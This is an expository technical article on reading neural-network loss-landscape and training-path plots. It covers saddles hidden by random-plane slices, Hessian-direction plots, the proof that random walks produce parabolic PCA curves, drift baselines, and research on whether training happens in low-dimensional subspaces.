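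Early in training, the paths crossed the contours nearly at right angles, as they would if each step went straight downhill. Later, with small batches and weight decay, some paths ran almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution until Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate. The contours don't necessarily show the loss at each checkpoint, because a dot marks the checkpoint's projection onto the plane, while the contour beneath it gives the loss of the network at that point of the plane. If the plane captures only 40% of the variation, the two networks can be very different.

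Researchers still use this kind of plot. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that two components explained over 90% of the variance for a small digit network and a toy classifier. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) applies PCA to 51 checkpoints of a language model without centring them, arguing that centring removes the drift. But centring only moves the origin, so steady movement in one direction remains, as in the example with three checkpoints.

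### How a saddle can look like a minimum

The curvature in a random plane can also be misleading. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Where the gradient is zero, the Hessian's eigenvectors are the directions in which the surface curves independently, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. Such a point is a minimum if all the curvatures are positive and a saddle if some are negative.

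A two-dimensional slice of a loss surface can show a minimum where the full surface has a saddle. For example, a network with three weights and the loss L = ½(5x² + 5y² − z²) has curvatures of 5, 5 and −1 at the origin. The origin is a saddle, because moving along z lowers the loss. On the plane of u = (1, 1, 1)/√3 and v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the curvature is (5 + 5 − 1)/3 = 3 along u and (5 + 5)/2 = 5 along v, and the mixed term is zero. The loss at αu + βv is therefore ½(3α² + 5β²), a bowl with its minimum at the origin. About 59% of random planes through the origin show a minimum there.

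The curvature along a unit vector d is Σκᵢdᵢ², where the κᵢ are the eigenvalues and the dᵢ are the components of d along the eigenvectors. For a random direction in N dimensions, each dᵢ² averages 1/N, so the expected curvature is the mean of all the eigenvalues. With many weights, the curvature along most random directions is close to this mean, in which a few negative curvatures are averaged out.

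Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, measured how often random planes show a saddle in an artificial loss built with 1,000 curvatures of +1 and 800 of −1. Although almost half the directions lead downhill, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle. With equal numbers of positive and negative curvatures, about three quarters of the planes did.

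They recommend plotting the loss along the two eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative curvature. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, random planes showed a minimum and these Hessian planes showed a saddle:

| Network | Weights | Largest curvature | Most negative curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 5,007.9 | −16.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | 1,937.5 | −109.1 |

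Li and colleagues had already warned that a bowl in a random plane shows only that positive curvatures dominate, so they computed the extreme eigenvalues across their plots. In the regions that looked convex, the negative curvatures were insignificant, and for a DenseNet they were less than 1% of the positive ones over a large area. The ResNet-56 in the table fits that result, with a ratio of 0.3%, but the ratio for DenseNet-121 is 5.6%. Moving DenseNet-121 a short way along its direction of most negative curvature cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten. The saddle was therefore real, but leaving it would not have helped, because the loss on test images was large at the new point.

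### The cost of Hessian directions

The Hessian of ResNet-56 would have about 730 billion entries, but finding a few of its eigenvectors does not require storing the matrix. One can compute the Hessian's product with any vector v by taking the gradient of the loss, forming the gradient's dot product with v, and differentiating the result. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian and rescaling it to length 1 turns it towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. Böttcher and Wheeler used a faster method based on the same products. To find the extreme curvature of the opposite sign, they subtracted the first eigenvalue from each diagonal entry of the Hessian and repeated the search.

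Each product needs a second backward pass through the network. This can be awkward in language models because their software often merges several operations to save time. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) had to use a basic version of the attention calculation because the merged versions do not support a second pass.

The directions can also change during training. According to *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026), the leading eigenvectors can rotate or swap places while the space they span stays fairly stable. Two Hessian plots from different checkpoints may therefore have different axes, even if the axes are labeled first and second in both.

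Sampling the loss along more directions would leave less out, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of directions. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that samples the loss along two to five leading Hessian eigenvectors and summarises how its low regions connect. With 11 points per direction, a plane takes 121 evaluations of the loss and a five-dimensional grid takes 161,051. The paper uses planes for 25 checkpoints of MultiBERT, a family of language models. Between 20,000 and 40,000 training steps in one run, the plotted surface became smoother, while the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rose. The two measures can disagree because the eigenvalues describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

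### Loss plots of recent models

Random planes remain common in papers about new models, often as a brief illustration. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) uses one to judge whether the optimization problem near its solution is simple or complex. Böttcher and Wheeler's examples undermine this kind of inference. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) is more careful, describing its plots as qualitative and estimating the largest Hessian eigenvalue separately.

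A large language model's loss surface can look flat or steep depending on the direction of the slice. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models with seven or eight billion weights along random directions and recorded their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed, so the plot looked like a basin with a flat floor. When the researchers searched for the most damaging direction of the same length, even a small step destroyed every ability they tested.

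The flat floor depends on how Chen and colleagues measured performance. They scored each test answer as right or wrong, so a model could become less confident without its score falling. When they used tests based on the probabilities the model assigned, the surface was smooth.

They also tested how many directions the basin covers. For one model and a safety test, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Testing 44 random directions is enough to show this if they all pass, because the chance of that would be below 1% if the true share were 90% or less. But the result does not rule out a rare harmful direction that training might follow. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original gave a slice much like the random ones, while safety collapsed quickly along the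 direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the loss surfaces of the language model LLaMA-3 8B before and after fine-tuning. It uses the gradient to choose the plotting directions and reports a structural difference of 12.79% for harmful data and 71.98% for general data. The paper infers that fine-tuning preserves the parts of the loss surface that matter for safety. Those percentages apply only to the plotted directions, and Chen and colleagues' results show that the surface can look quite different along others.

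## The 2018 proof that random walks give the same plots

Lorch's training paths looked smooth in principal component plots, and Li and colleagues found up to 90% of the variation in two components. In a poster, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein of Google Brain wrote that such results seemed to suggest that training is partly random, but that the network mostly moves in a small number of dimensions and does so consistently. To check this, they ran PCA on a random walk, a path in which every step is pure noise, and also got smooth curves and high percentages.

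### A result from influenza research

Part of the mathematics had appeared a year earlier in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017), which studied H3N2, a flu strain. H3N2 has circulated since 1968 and keeps changing in ways that help it escape antibodies. Researchers had mapped its variants, placing two farther apart when antibodies against one worked less well against the other. A two-dimensional map predicted measurements it had not used about as well as maps with more dimensions did. This did not show that the virus could change in only a few independent ways, because a random walk in many dimensions can also appear low-dimensional.

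Moore and Ahmed simulated a virus that took a random walk in 100 dimensions and mapped it by the same procedure. Two dimensions again predicted the measurements as well as more dimensions did. When they averaged the real data by year, the squared distance between two years grew in proportion to the time between them, which is typical of a walk in many dimensions. They concluded that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the data.

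They also worked out how much variance each principal component of a long random walk explains. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein built on this by deriving the shape of the plotted path, adding momentum and a loss surface, and comparing the results with real training.

### Deriving the baseline

Consider a walk of n points whose steps have length 1 and random directions. Random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if there are far more dimensions than steps, we can treat all the steps as exactly perpendicular.

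Let X be the centred matrix with one row per point, and let G = XXᵀ be the small n × n matrix of dot products. The eigenvalues of G give the explained variance.

1. Let D be the matrix that subtracts each row of X from the next. Then DX lists the n − 1 steps. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so DGDᵀ is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
2. Define L = DᵀD. Multiplying the equation in step 1 by Dᵀ on the left and D on the right gives LGL = L. L therefore reverses the effect of G on any list of numbers that adds up to zero. An eigenvector of L with a nonzero eigenvalue ℓ is also an eigenvector of G, with eigenvalue 1/ℓ.
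3. L has 2 on its diagonal, except for a 1 in the first and last places, and −1 next to the diagonal. Away from the ends, it turns a list u into 2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1).
4. Try the wave u(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n). Because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, L multiplies this wave by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). The first and last rows work too, since u(0) = u(1) and u(n + 1) = u(n).
5. The eigenvalues of G are therefore λₖ = 1/(2(1 − cos(πk/n))), for k from 1 to n − 1.

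For a long walk and an early component, 1 − cos(πk/n) is close to π²k²/(2n²), so λₖ is close to n²/(π²k²). All the eigenvalues add up to (n² − 1)/6. Component k therefore explains a share of

6/(π²k²).

For a random walk, PC1 explains 60.8% of the variance, PC2 15.2% and PC3 6.8%. The first two components together explain 76%, which both papers round to 80%. The first 12 explain 95%, and the first 66 explain 99%. This random-walk baseline doesn't depend on the number of weights or, once the walk is long, on the number of steps.

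The three-checkpoint example from earlier is a walk with two perpendicular steps, so the formula in step 5 should give its eigenvalues exactly. With n = 3, the cosines are 0.5 and −0.5, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3, and their shares are 75% and 25%, as before.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that they corrected several errors in Moore and Ahmed's earlier paper, including the sum of the eigenvalues. However, Moore and Ahmed's sum, (n² − 1)/6, correctly gives 4/3 for three checkpoints. The 2018 formula, n(n + 1)/2, gives 6 because it applies to a walk that has not been centred. The difference doesn't affect the final result, since the 2018 paper rescales the shares to add up to 1. Moore and Ahmed did make an error in their formula for short walks, which is missing a factor of 3.

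The 2018 derivation also takes a shortcut by replacing the matrix of the walk with that of a walk that returns to its starting point, on the grounds that the difference becomes negligible as the matrix grows. But the components of a closed walk come in pairs with equal variance, so plotting PC1 against PC2 would give a circle. The paper's formula is still correct for an open walk, and a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched it closely. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer wrote that the analysis had "an extremely precarious level of rigor". The five-step derivation above avoids the shortcut for the basic walk, because it is exact for any number of perpendicular steps of equal length.

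### Why the plot is a parabola

The scores on each component are the entries of its eigenvector times √λ. They follow

PCₖ = (A/k)·cos(kθ),

where A sets the scale and θ runs from almost 0° to almost 180° during the walk. PC1 is half a wave, PC2 is a full wave with half the height, and PC3 is one and a half waves with a third of the height. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves.

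The signs of the components are arbitrary, so we can flip both. PC1 then rises throughout the walk, while PC2 rises until halfway and then falls. Lorch found this pattern in training and could not interpret it. The random walk produces it without any network, data or loss. The walk also explains the Lissajous curve that Lorch found at a momentum of 0.5, where a damped spring's swings would have faded too quickly.

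PC2 turns back because the midpoint of the path lies well off the straight line from start to end, which is also why random walks traced a semicircle in the plots by Goodfellow and colleagues. PC1 mostly follows that line, and PC2 shows the departure from it. The simplest case is the three-checkpoint path, which rises to the middle point and then falls.

The derivation requires steps that are perpendicular and equal in length, but they don't have to be random. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, all starting at 0, and training raises the first weight to 1, then the second, and so on in order. This path isn't random, and each step might teach the network something useful, but its principal component plots would still match those of a random walk. A parabola is therefore not evidence that training consists of noise.

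The number of dimensions in a random walk affects the shape of its plot more than it affects the percentage of variance each component explains. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows plots of PC1 and PC2 for walks with increasing numbers of dimensions. A five-dimensional walk looks irregular, but a smooth shape begins to appear with 25 dimensions and becomes clearer with 100 and 500. In simulations by Moore and Ahmed, PC1's average share stayed close to the theoretical 61% regardless of the number of dimensions, though it varied more from walk to walk when there were few dimensions.

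Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein emphasise that the noise can have almost any distribution, provided that its average is zero and it spreads over many more directions than there are steps. Noise confined to a few directions would break the assumption that the steps are perpendicular. The pair also tried 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions with noise that was stronger in some directions than others, and the curves were less clean but had the same general shapes.

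### Measuring from the start or the end

The baseline changes if PCA does not subtract the mean, as in some training plots that put the first or last checkpoint at the origin. Neither paper includes the baseline values for this case, but they follow from a similar calculation.

If the walk starts at the origin, the dot product of two points is the number of steps they share. Points 3 and 8, for example, share the first three steps, so their dot product is 3. The eigenvectors of the matrix of these dot products are sine waves that begin at zero, and component k accounts for a share of 8/(π²(2k − 1)²). Putting the end of the walk at the origin gives the same shares, because a reversed random walk is also a random walk.

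| | Mean subtracted | Measured from the start or end |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 60.8% | 81.1% |
| PC2 | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| PC3 | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| First two together | 76.0% | 90.1% |
| First twelve together | 95.1% | 98.3% |

A training path with 90% captured by two components could therefore be a random walk if the software did not centre the data. With centring, 90% would be well above the random-walk baseline. Li and colleagues subtracted the final weights before PCA and reported between 40% and 90%. The lower end is below the baseline with or without centring, which would make sense if those paths had stopped moving away and were circling a solution.

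The turning point also depends on the origin. When positions are measured from the start of the walk, PC1 follows sin θ and PC2 follows sin 3θ as θ runs from 0° to 90°, so PC2 peaks at 30°, a third of the way through. When they are measured from the end, the turn comes two thirds of the way through. In a 10,000-step run, this change of origin moves the turn from iteration 3,333 to iteration 6,667, so it would be a mistake to read the turn as an event in training.

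### How little drift it takes

Training does lower the loss, so its steps presumably share some direction. Suppose each step combines noise of length s with a much smaller step of length d that always points the same way. This shared part is the drift. After centring, the drift adds d²n(n² − 1)/12 to the total of the eigenvalues and the noise adds s²(n² − 1)/6. The ratio of drift to noise is

d²n/(2s²).

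For n = 1,000, the two contributions are equal when d is only 4.5% of s. The drift is hard to see in a single step, but it accumulates in a straight line, so after 1,000 steps it has moved the network 45s, while the noise has moved it only about 32s. Over 150,000 steps, a drift of 0.37% of s would be enough to make the contributions equal.

The next table gives the shares for 1,000 centred points. These figures come from extending the calculation above to include drift, and neither paper reports them.

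| Drift as a percentage of the noise step | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 15% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 4.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 98% | 0.7% |

The network can move mostly sideways at each step even when PC1's share is 93%. In the fourth row, noise makes up 99% of the squared length of each step. Saving fewer checkpoints doesn't change PC1's share. If only every tenth checkpoint is saved, the drift between neighbouring points is ten times larger and the noise about three times larger, but there are a tenth as many points, so the ratio of total drift to total noise stays the same.

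Drift stretches the parabola along PC1 but otherwise hardly changes the shape of the plot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein cover the theory of drift only in a footnote, where they say that in a long walk PC1 follows the drift and the remaining components behave as they would without it. PC2 can therefore rise and fall as usual even when PC1 shows real progress.

In a long random walk, the first eigenvalue is four times the second. In older experiments, Kordos and Duch usually found a ratio of about ten, which suggests that their small networks moved more directly than a random walk. However, their networks had few weights, so this ratio would also vary more by chance.

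Moore and Ahmed offer a way to distinguish lasting directions from those that PCA has fitted to one path. They ran PCA on the first half of a walk and measured how much the second half varied along the same components. In a walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions, the dominance of PC1 largely disappeared, and it disappeared almost completely when they cut the second half into pieces of 25 steps and averaged the results. In another walk, 14 of the 100 dimensions had 100 times as much variance as the rest, and the method correctly showed 14 strong components. In training, a steady drift should continue along the first half's PC1 during the second half, while a random walk has no tendency to do so.

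### Momentum and a bowl-shaped loss

With momentum, each step includes a fraction μ of the previous one, so neighbouring steps are no longer perpendicular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the components are still waves and that their shares of the variance approach the same baseline in a very long walk. In a shorter walk, the early components account for more of the variance. Their formula in effect divides each λₖ by 1 + μ² − 2μ cos(πk/n). At μ = 0.9, this multiplies the variance of the slowest waves by about 100 and cuts that of the fastest waves to about a quarter. The weaker fast waves probably explain why Lorch's paths changed from jagged lines to smooth arcs as momentum increased.

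A random walk also ignores the loss, so the 2018 paper adds a bowl-shaped loss surface. Before each noise step, the network moves a fraction α of the way back to the minimum. If it starts there, it first wanders away as in a free random walk. The pull grows with distance and balances the noise at a radius of

1/√(α(2 − α))

noise steps. For α = 0.01, this radius is about 7 and the network approaches it after roughly 50 steps. From then on it wanders around a sphere of that radius. In one or two dimensions it would keep passing near the minimum, but in very many dimensions it practically never does, because some of its coordinates are always away from zero.

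A short record of such a path still looks like a free random walk. Over 1,000 steps, the plots were almost identical to those of a free walk at α = 0.0001, visibly different at α = 0.001 and unrecognizable at α = 0.1. A stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly over the components because the path no longer drifts in one direction for long.

Real loss surfaces are steep in some directions and shallow in others. The training path soon settles in the steep directions but keeps wandering in the shallow ones, so the shallow directions come to dominate PCA. In a bowl like this, the most prominent movement in a principal component plot therefore changes the loss least for its size.

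### Trained networks against the baseline

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the baseline with two trained models, a linear classifier and ResNet-50. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, reaching 29.1% accuracy, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, reaching 71.5%. They saved the weights every 100 steps throughout training, and after every step in three 1,500-step windows at the beginning, middle and end. Before running PCA, they projected ResNet-50's 25 million weights onto 30,000 random directions, which roughly preserves the relative distances between checkpoints.

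In the middle of training, the ResNet-50 plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. The variance of the later components also closely matched that of a random walk, but PC1 had much more variance than a random walk would have, especially at the end of training. The ends of the parabola turned slightly outward, and the researchers inferred that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods, as in a random walk with drift.

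At first, the linear model followed a more directed path than a random walk. By the middle of training, the shares of the variance in all components except PC1 had become more even, as they do when a walk has settled in a bowl. Towards the end, noise dominated the plots of the model's later components.

Both models took larger steps early in training, which gave the plots of the whole run long tails. To test whether step size alone could explain this shape, the researchers trained a linear regression model with 10,000 weights on artificial data, and its steps shrank exponentially. A random walk whose noise shrank at the same rate produced very similar plots. The walk matched only the sizes of the model's steps, so the similar plots show little about the direction in which the regression model moved.

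One of the NIPS reviewers asked why the experiment used only ResNet-50's sixth convolutional layer, and whether other layers behaved the same way. The final paper describes saving all the parameters, although its conclusion still refers to "a layer". The same reviewer wanted a test on a small fully connected network. The poster by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reports that the training of a small network on MNIST also resembled a random walk, most closely early on.

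These comparisons show that most of what was visible in the plots would have looked the same if ResNet-50's weights had followed a random walk. The actual training was not a random walk, which would not have produced a network that labels 71.5% of the images correctly.

### Waves from smooth data

Similar patterns appear in data unrelated to neural networks. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* mentions *The History and Geography of Human Genes*, a 1994 book by Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues that applied PCA to genetic data and found periodic effects.

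Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) gives a more general account for neuroscience. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that Shinn showed PCA can produce oscillating components from signals that do not oscillate. This happens when the signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when they share a shape but occur at different times. PCA finds patterns that capture as much variance as possible, and slow waves efficiently describe anything that changes gradually. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

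*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of different timing. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the rate at which z changes. There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component that resembles z′. It rises above zero while the bell is growing and falls below zero while the bell is shrinking, and could easily pass for a separate process.

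The same equation suggests another way to get Lorch's pattern. If many weights follow one S-shaped curve at slightly different times, the first component is that curve, which rises throughout. The second is its rate of change, which rises until the curve is steepest and then falls. The plot again looks like an arch, although this network has no noise and learns only one thing.

### When a turning point means something

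In the example with the S-shaped curve, the turn in PC2 is meaningful because it marks when the weights change fastest. A reader made a similar point in the comments on *the purposeful drunkard*. The post itself warns against reading too much into such curves. Its author and Nina Panickssery had used an algorithm that randomly explores the weights around a trained network, and when the PCA plot showed a strange, regular curve, they decided that the algorithm must be biased in some hidden direction. The author later tried the same plot on plain random walks and found similar shapes. The author had also seen people interpret such curves in the activity of successive layers as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers.

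The reader agreed that published work contains mistakes of this kind, but argued that a Lissajous-like plot can still have meaningful turning points. If a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to act as a "developmental clock", and PC2 tends to turn at the midpoint of development, which may be far from the middle of the run. The reader had seen this in several systems but had not finished a proof, and advised taking the account "with a grain of salt". Another commenter vaguely remembered a talk in which PC2 turned at different times in different training setups, perhaps when each model began to overfit.

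To support such an interpretation, researchers need a measurement that does not come from the PCA, such as a sudden rise in accuracy on one kind of question or the point where test loss begins to increase. The turn should coincide with that event in repeated runs and move with it when a change in the data or learning rate makes the event happen earlier or later. A turn away from the middle of the run is not enough by itself, because a random walk also turns early if its steps shrink during the run.

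Researchers can also check whether a turn in PC2 marks a real transition by changing the window. Suppose PC2 turns at iteration 4,000 of 10,000, and they repeat the PCA with only the first 7,000. If the turn marks a real transition that dominates the path, it should stay near 4,000. In a random walk with equal steps, the turn always falls in the middle of the window, so it moves from 5,000 to 3,500.

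A third commenter suggested shuffling the data many times and checking whether the original eigenvalues were unusually large. This would not work if the shuffling put the checkpoints in a random order. Neighbouring checkpoints would no longer be close together and the variance would spread across many components, so even a pure random walk would appear to have significant structure. Shuffling the steps and adding them up again keeps the path continuous, but it also preserves any drift, because the same steps lead to the same endpoint in any order. The steps also need new random directions, and *Progressive Cramming* (2026) builds its baseline this way.

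## Whether training really stays in a few dimensions, 2018–2026

The idea that a network trains in only a few dimensions combines three claims: that the path varies mostly along a few directions, that the gradient lies mostly in a few directions, and that training would still work if the network could move only in those directions. PCA of checkpoints measures only the path, so finding that two principal components hold 95% of the variance of a training run supports only the first claim. A random walk can also produce high percentages. Testing the other two claims requires different experiments.

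### The gradient and the steepest directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, compared the gradient with the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. In a network that sorts data into k classes, about k eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Gur-Ari and colleagues call the space spanned by those k eigenvectors the top subspace. They computed

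f = ‖g_top‖²/‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient over the whole training set and g_top is its projection onto the top subspace.

They trained an MLP on MNIST and two image networks on CIFAR-10. In each case f started small and soon rose close to 1. For the MLP, this means ten of about 90,000 directions held almost the entire gradient. The top subspace also changed slowly after the first 100 steps or so, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly.

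For a wider range of networks, they used a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. They estimated that this cosine is about 0.87 for a random vector in the top subspace, and it is close to zero for a random vector in the whole weight space. The averages they measured ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The cosine was still 0.86 when the training labels were random, so the gradient can concentrate in the top subspace even when there is no rule to learn.

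A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If g_top is almost as long as g, a step along g_top alone should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that gradient descent "may happen mostly in this subspace".

### Removing most of each update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this suggestion by restricting training. They used an MLP on 5,000 MNIST images, an image network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences. They trained each network normally until a running average of ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ exceeded 0.95, which corresponds to about 90% of the squared length. They then continued training in three ways, recomputing the top subspace at every step:

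| Part of each update they kept | Training loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| All of it | Kept falling |
| Only the part in the top subspace | Stopped falling, then slowly rose |
| Only the part outside the top subspace | Fell about as well as with the full update |

Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the image network and 69% for the transformer, so both were still far from fully trained. Training within the top subspace also failed with momentum and with Adam, although their updates aligned less closely with that subspace.

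Song and colleagues compared optimizers by measuring how far each one moved along the parts of the gradient inside and outside the top subspace, relative to the size of each part. For plain gradient descent on the transformer, both values were 0.01, the learning rate. Momentum lowered the value inside the subspace to 0.007 and raised the value outside it to 0.083. Across their experiments, higher values outside the subspace were associated with faster training.

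The steep directions still affect stability. *BSFA* (2025) separately scaled the parts of the update inside and outside the top subspace. The outside part largely determined the speed of training, while the inside part mainly affected how smoothly the loss fell. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the part inside the top subspace from the first step onwards. Accuracy was often as good as with ordinary training or better, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the comparison for training in which several machines work separately and periodically average their updates. It also found that the updates outside the top subspace were enough for training, unlike those inside it.

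Researchers usually call everything outside the top subspace the "bulk". *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses the word for directions in which a small change to the starting weights remains almost unchanged after training. It reports that training restricted to these directions fails. Training hardly acts along them, so this finding is compatible with the opposite result for the usual bulk.

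### Why the gradient and the path point in different directions

Song and colleagues traced the alignment to noise from the random batches. When they switched the MLP to the full training set at step 20,000, the share of the gradient in the top subspace quickly fell to nearly zero. The alignment returned when they switched from the full set to random batches. Yet training with and without this noise followed almost the same path.

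They explain this with a valley that has steep walls and a gently sloping floor:

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

At (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely along x. But moving to x = 0 only lowers the loss from 0.175 to 0.125, and any further improvement requires changing y.

In their simulation, training starts at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.0001, and noise pushes x by 0.01y in a random direction at each step. Once x has settled near zero, a typical step is about 100 times longer along x than along y. But the steps along x keep cancelling while those along y add up, so over 20,000 steps y falls from 1 to about 0.14 and x mostly stays within a few hundredths of zero. If we ran PCA on this path, PC1 would point almost exactly along y and explain about 99% of the variance. The 99% figure is not in the paper, but it follows from their settings. The gradient and the path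 are therefore both nearly one-dimensional, but in perpendicular directions.

This also explains why the two experiments don't contradict each other. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient at individual moments, when it mostly points back towards the valley floor. Training restricted to the top subspace can correct sideways errors but can't move along the floor. The first-order argument holds for a single step, but it doesn't guarantee that the same directions will keep lowering the loss. PCA mainly records movement that accumulates, which is why Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein expected shallow directions to dominate it.

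A large learning rate can also cause the sideways movement, even without noise. Gradient descent overshoots in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and bounces between the valley's walls. Song and colleagues found that the gradient then aligns with the top subspace even without random batches, and that training again stopped making progress when they kept only the part of the update in that subspace. They present the valley as a plausible but unproven explanation. It is supported by the fact that the weights stayed close to the switching point when training could use only the top subspace.

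### Retraining inside an earlier path

Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, instead restricted training to directions found by PCA. They trained ResNet8, an image network with 78,330 weights, on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights after each of 30 epochs. They ran PCA on these checkpoints, then retrained the network from its starting weights, letting its weights move only along the first 15 components. Test accuracy was 85.18%, compared with 83.84% for ordinary training. Earlier experiments with 7,982 random directions had reached only 58.35%, or 70.26% when the directions changed at every step.

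They also reported that five components held over 90% of the variance. The first five components of a 30-point random walk hold 89% of its variance, so the 90% figure adds little support. The retraining is much better evidence that a small subspace is enough.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using 40 directions and 11 kinds of network. Three of them show the pattern:

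| Network | Ordinary training, 50 epochs | Ordinary training, 200 epochs | Retraining in 40 directions from the first 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 58.38% | 68.87% | 68.72% |
| DenseNet121 | 65.39% | 76.76% | 74.25% |
| Xception | 64.57% | 75.47% | 75.68% |

Retraining gave much higher accuracy than the original run had when sampling stopped. Some of this gain may come from reducing noise, as Li, Tan and colleagues suggest. At epoch 50 the learning rate was still high, so the weights were probably fluctuating within a region of low loss. Averaging the checkpoints cancels some of this fluctuation, and the averages lie in or near the same subspace.

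The main limitation is that the subspace had to come from an ordinary training run, free to move in every direction. Once that run is finished, even one dimension can be enough, because the line from the starting weights to the final weights contains the trained network. Li, Tan and colleagues also used their subspaces to speed up training with a more sophisticated optimizer, but more than 80% of the total time still went into the ordinary training that supplied the directions.

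When 90% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, ordinary training peaked at 49.3% test accuracy but ended at 24.8%. Retraining in only 30 directions ended at 51.0%, apparently because the restriction made the network less able to memorise the wrong labels.

### Physics networks against the baseline

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* includes a test with directions chosen before training, which avoids the problem of hindsight, along with PCA of the training paths. Physics-informed networks learn to solve an equation, using a loss derived from the equation instead of labelled examples. The paper compares a loss that squares the error in the equation with one based on an energy that the correct solution minimizes.

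For a one-dimensional problem and a network with 480 weights, the shares were:

| Path | PC1 | PC2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the energy loss | 78.7% | 16.4% | 95.1% |
| Training with the squared error | 79.7% | 12.5% | 92.2% |
| Random walk, mean subtracted | 60.8% | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| Random walk, measured from the start or end | 81.1% | 9.0% | 90.1% |

The paper centers its plots on the average of the trajectory, so the right baseline is the mean-subtracted random walk. PC1 is 18 or 19 percentage points above that baseline, but slightly below the other one.

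The baseline assumes far more dimensions than checkpoints, which is doubtful here because the network has only 480 weights and the paper uses the weights from every epoch. But this matters little for PC1. In a random walk with equal noise in 480 dimensions, PC1's share of the variance has a standard deviation of only about 1.7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

It would be surprising if these paths looked like random walks, because the loss uses the same 100 points at every step and so has no noise from random batches. The energy run also doesn't look like a random walk with constant drift. Enough drift to raise PC1 to about 80% would lower PC2 to about 8%, but PC2 was 16.4%. A smooth path that bends could produce both figures.

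The restricted training is more informative. Trained along only ten random directions, fixed in advance, the network reached the same final loss as with all 480 weights, though more slowly. In a harder problem about a deformed elastic disc, 50 random directions did about as well as all 775 weights. These networks clearly don't need all their dimensions, but the functions they have to learn are simple. Li, Tan and colleagues recount that an image network with 62,006 weights needed 2,900 random directions to reach 90% of its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

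### Drift and structure in a grokking network

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to answer new examples correctly only much later. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) studied this in small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after division by 97. Each network had about 290,000 weights and trained on half of the possible examples. The networks grokked on four of the six operations, after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average.

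Xu saved the attention weights, which control how a transformer combines information from different positions, every 100 steps. Xu then subtracted the mean and ran PCA on each weight matrix separately. In the runs that grokked, the first principal component explained 68–83% of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline.

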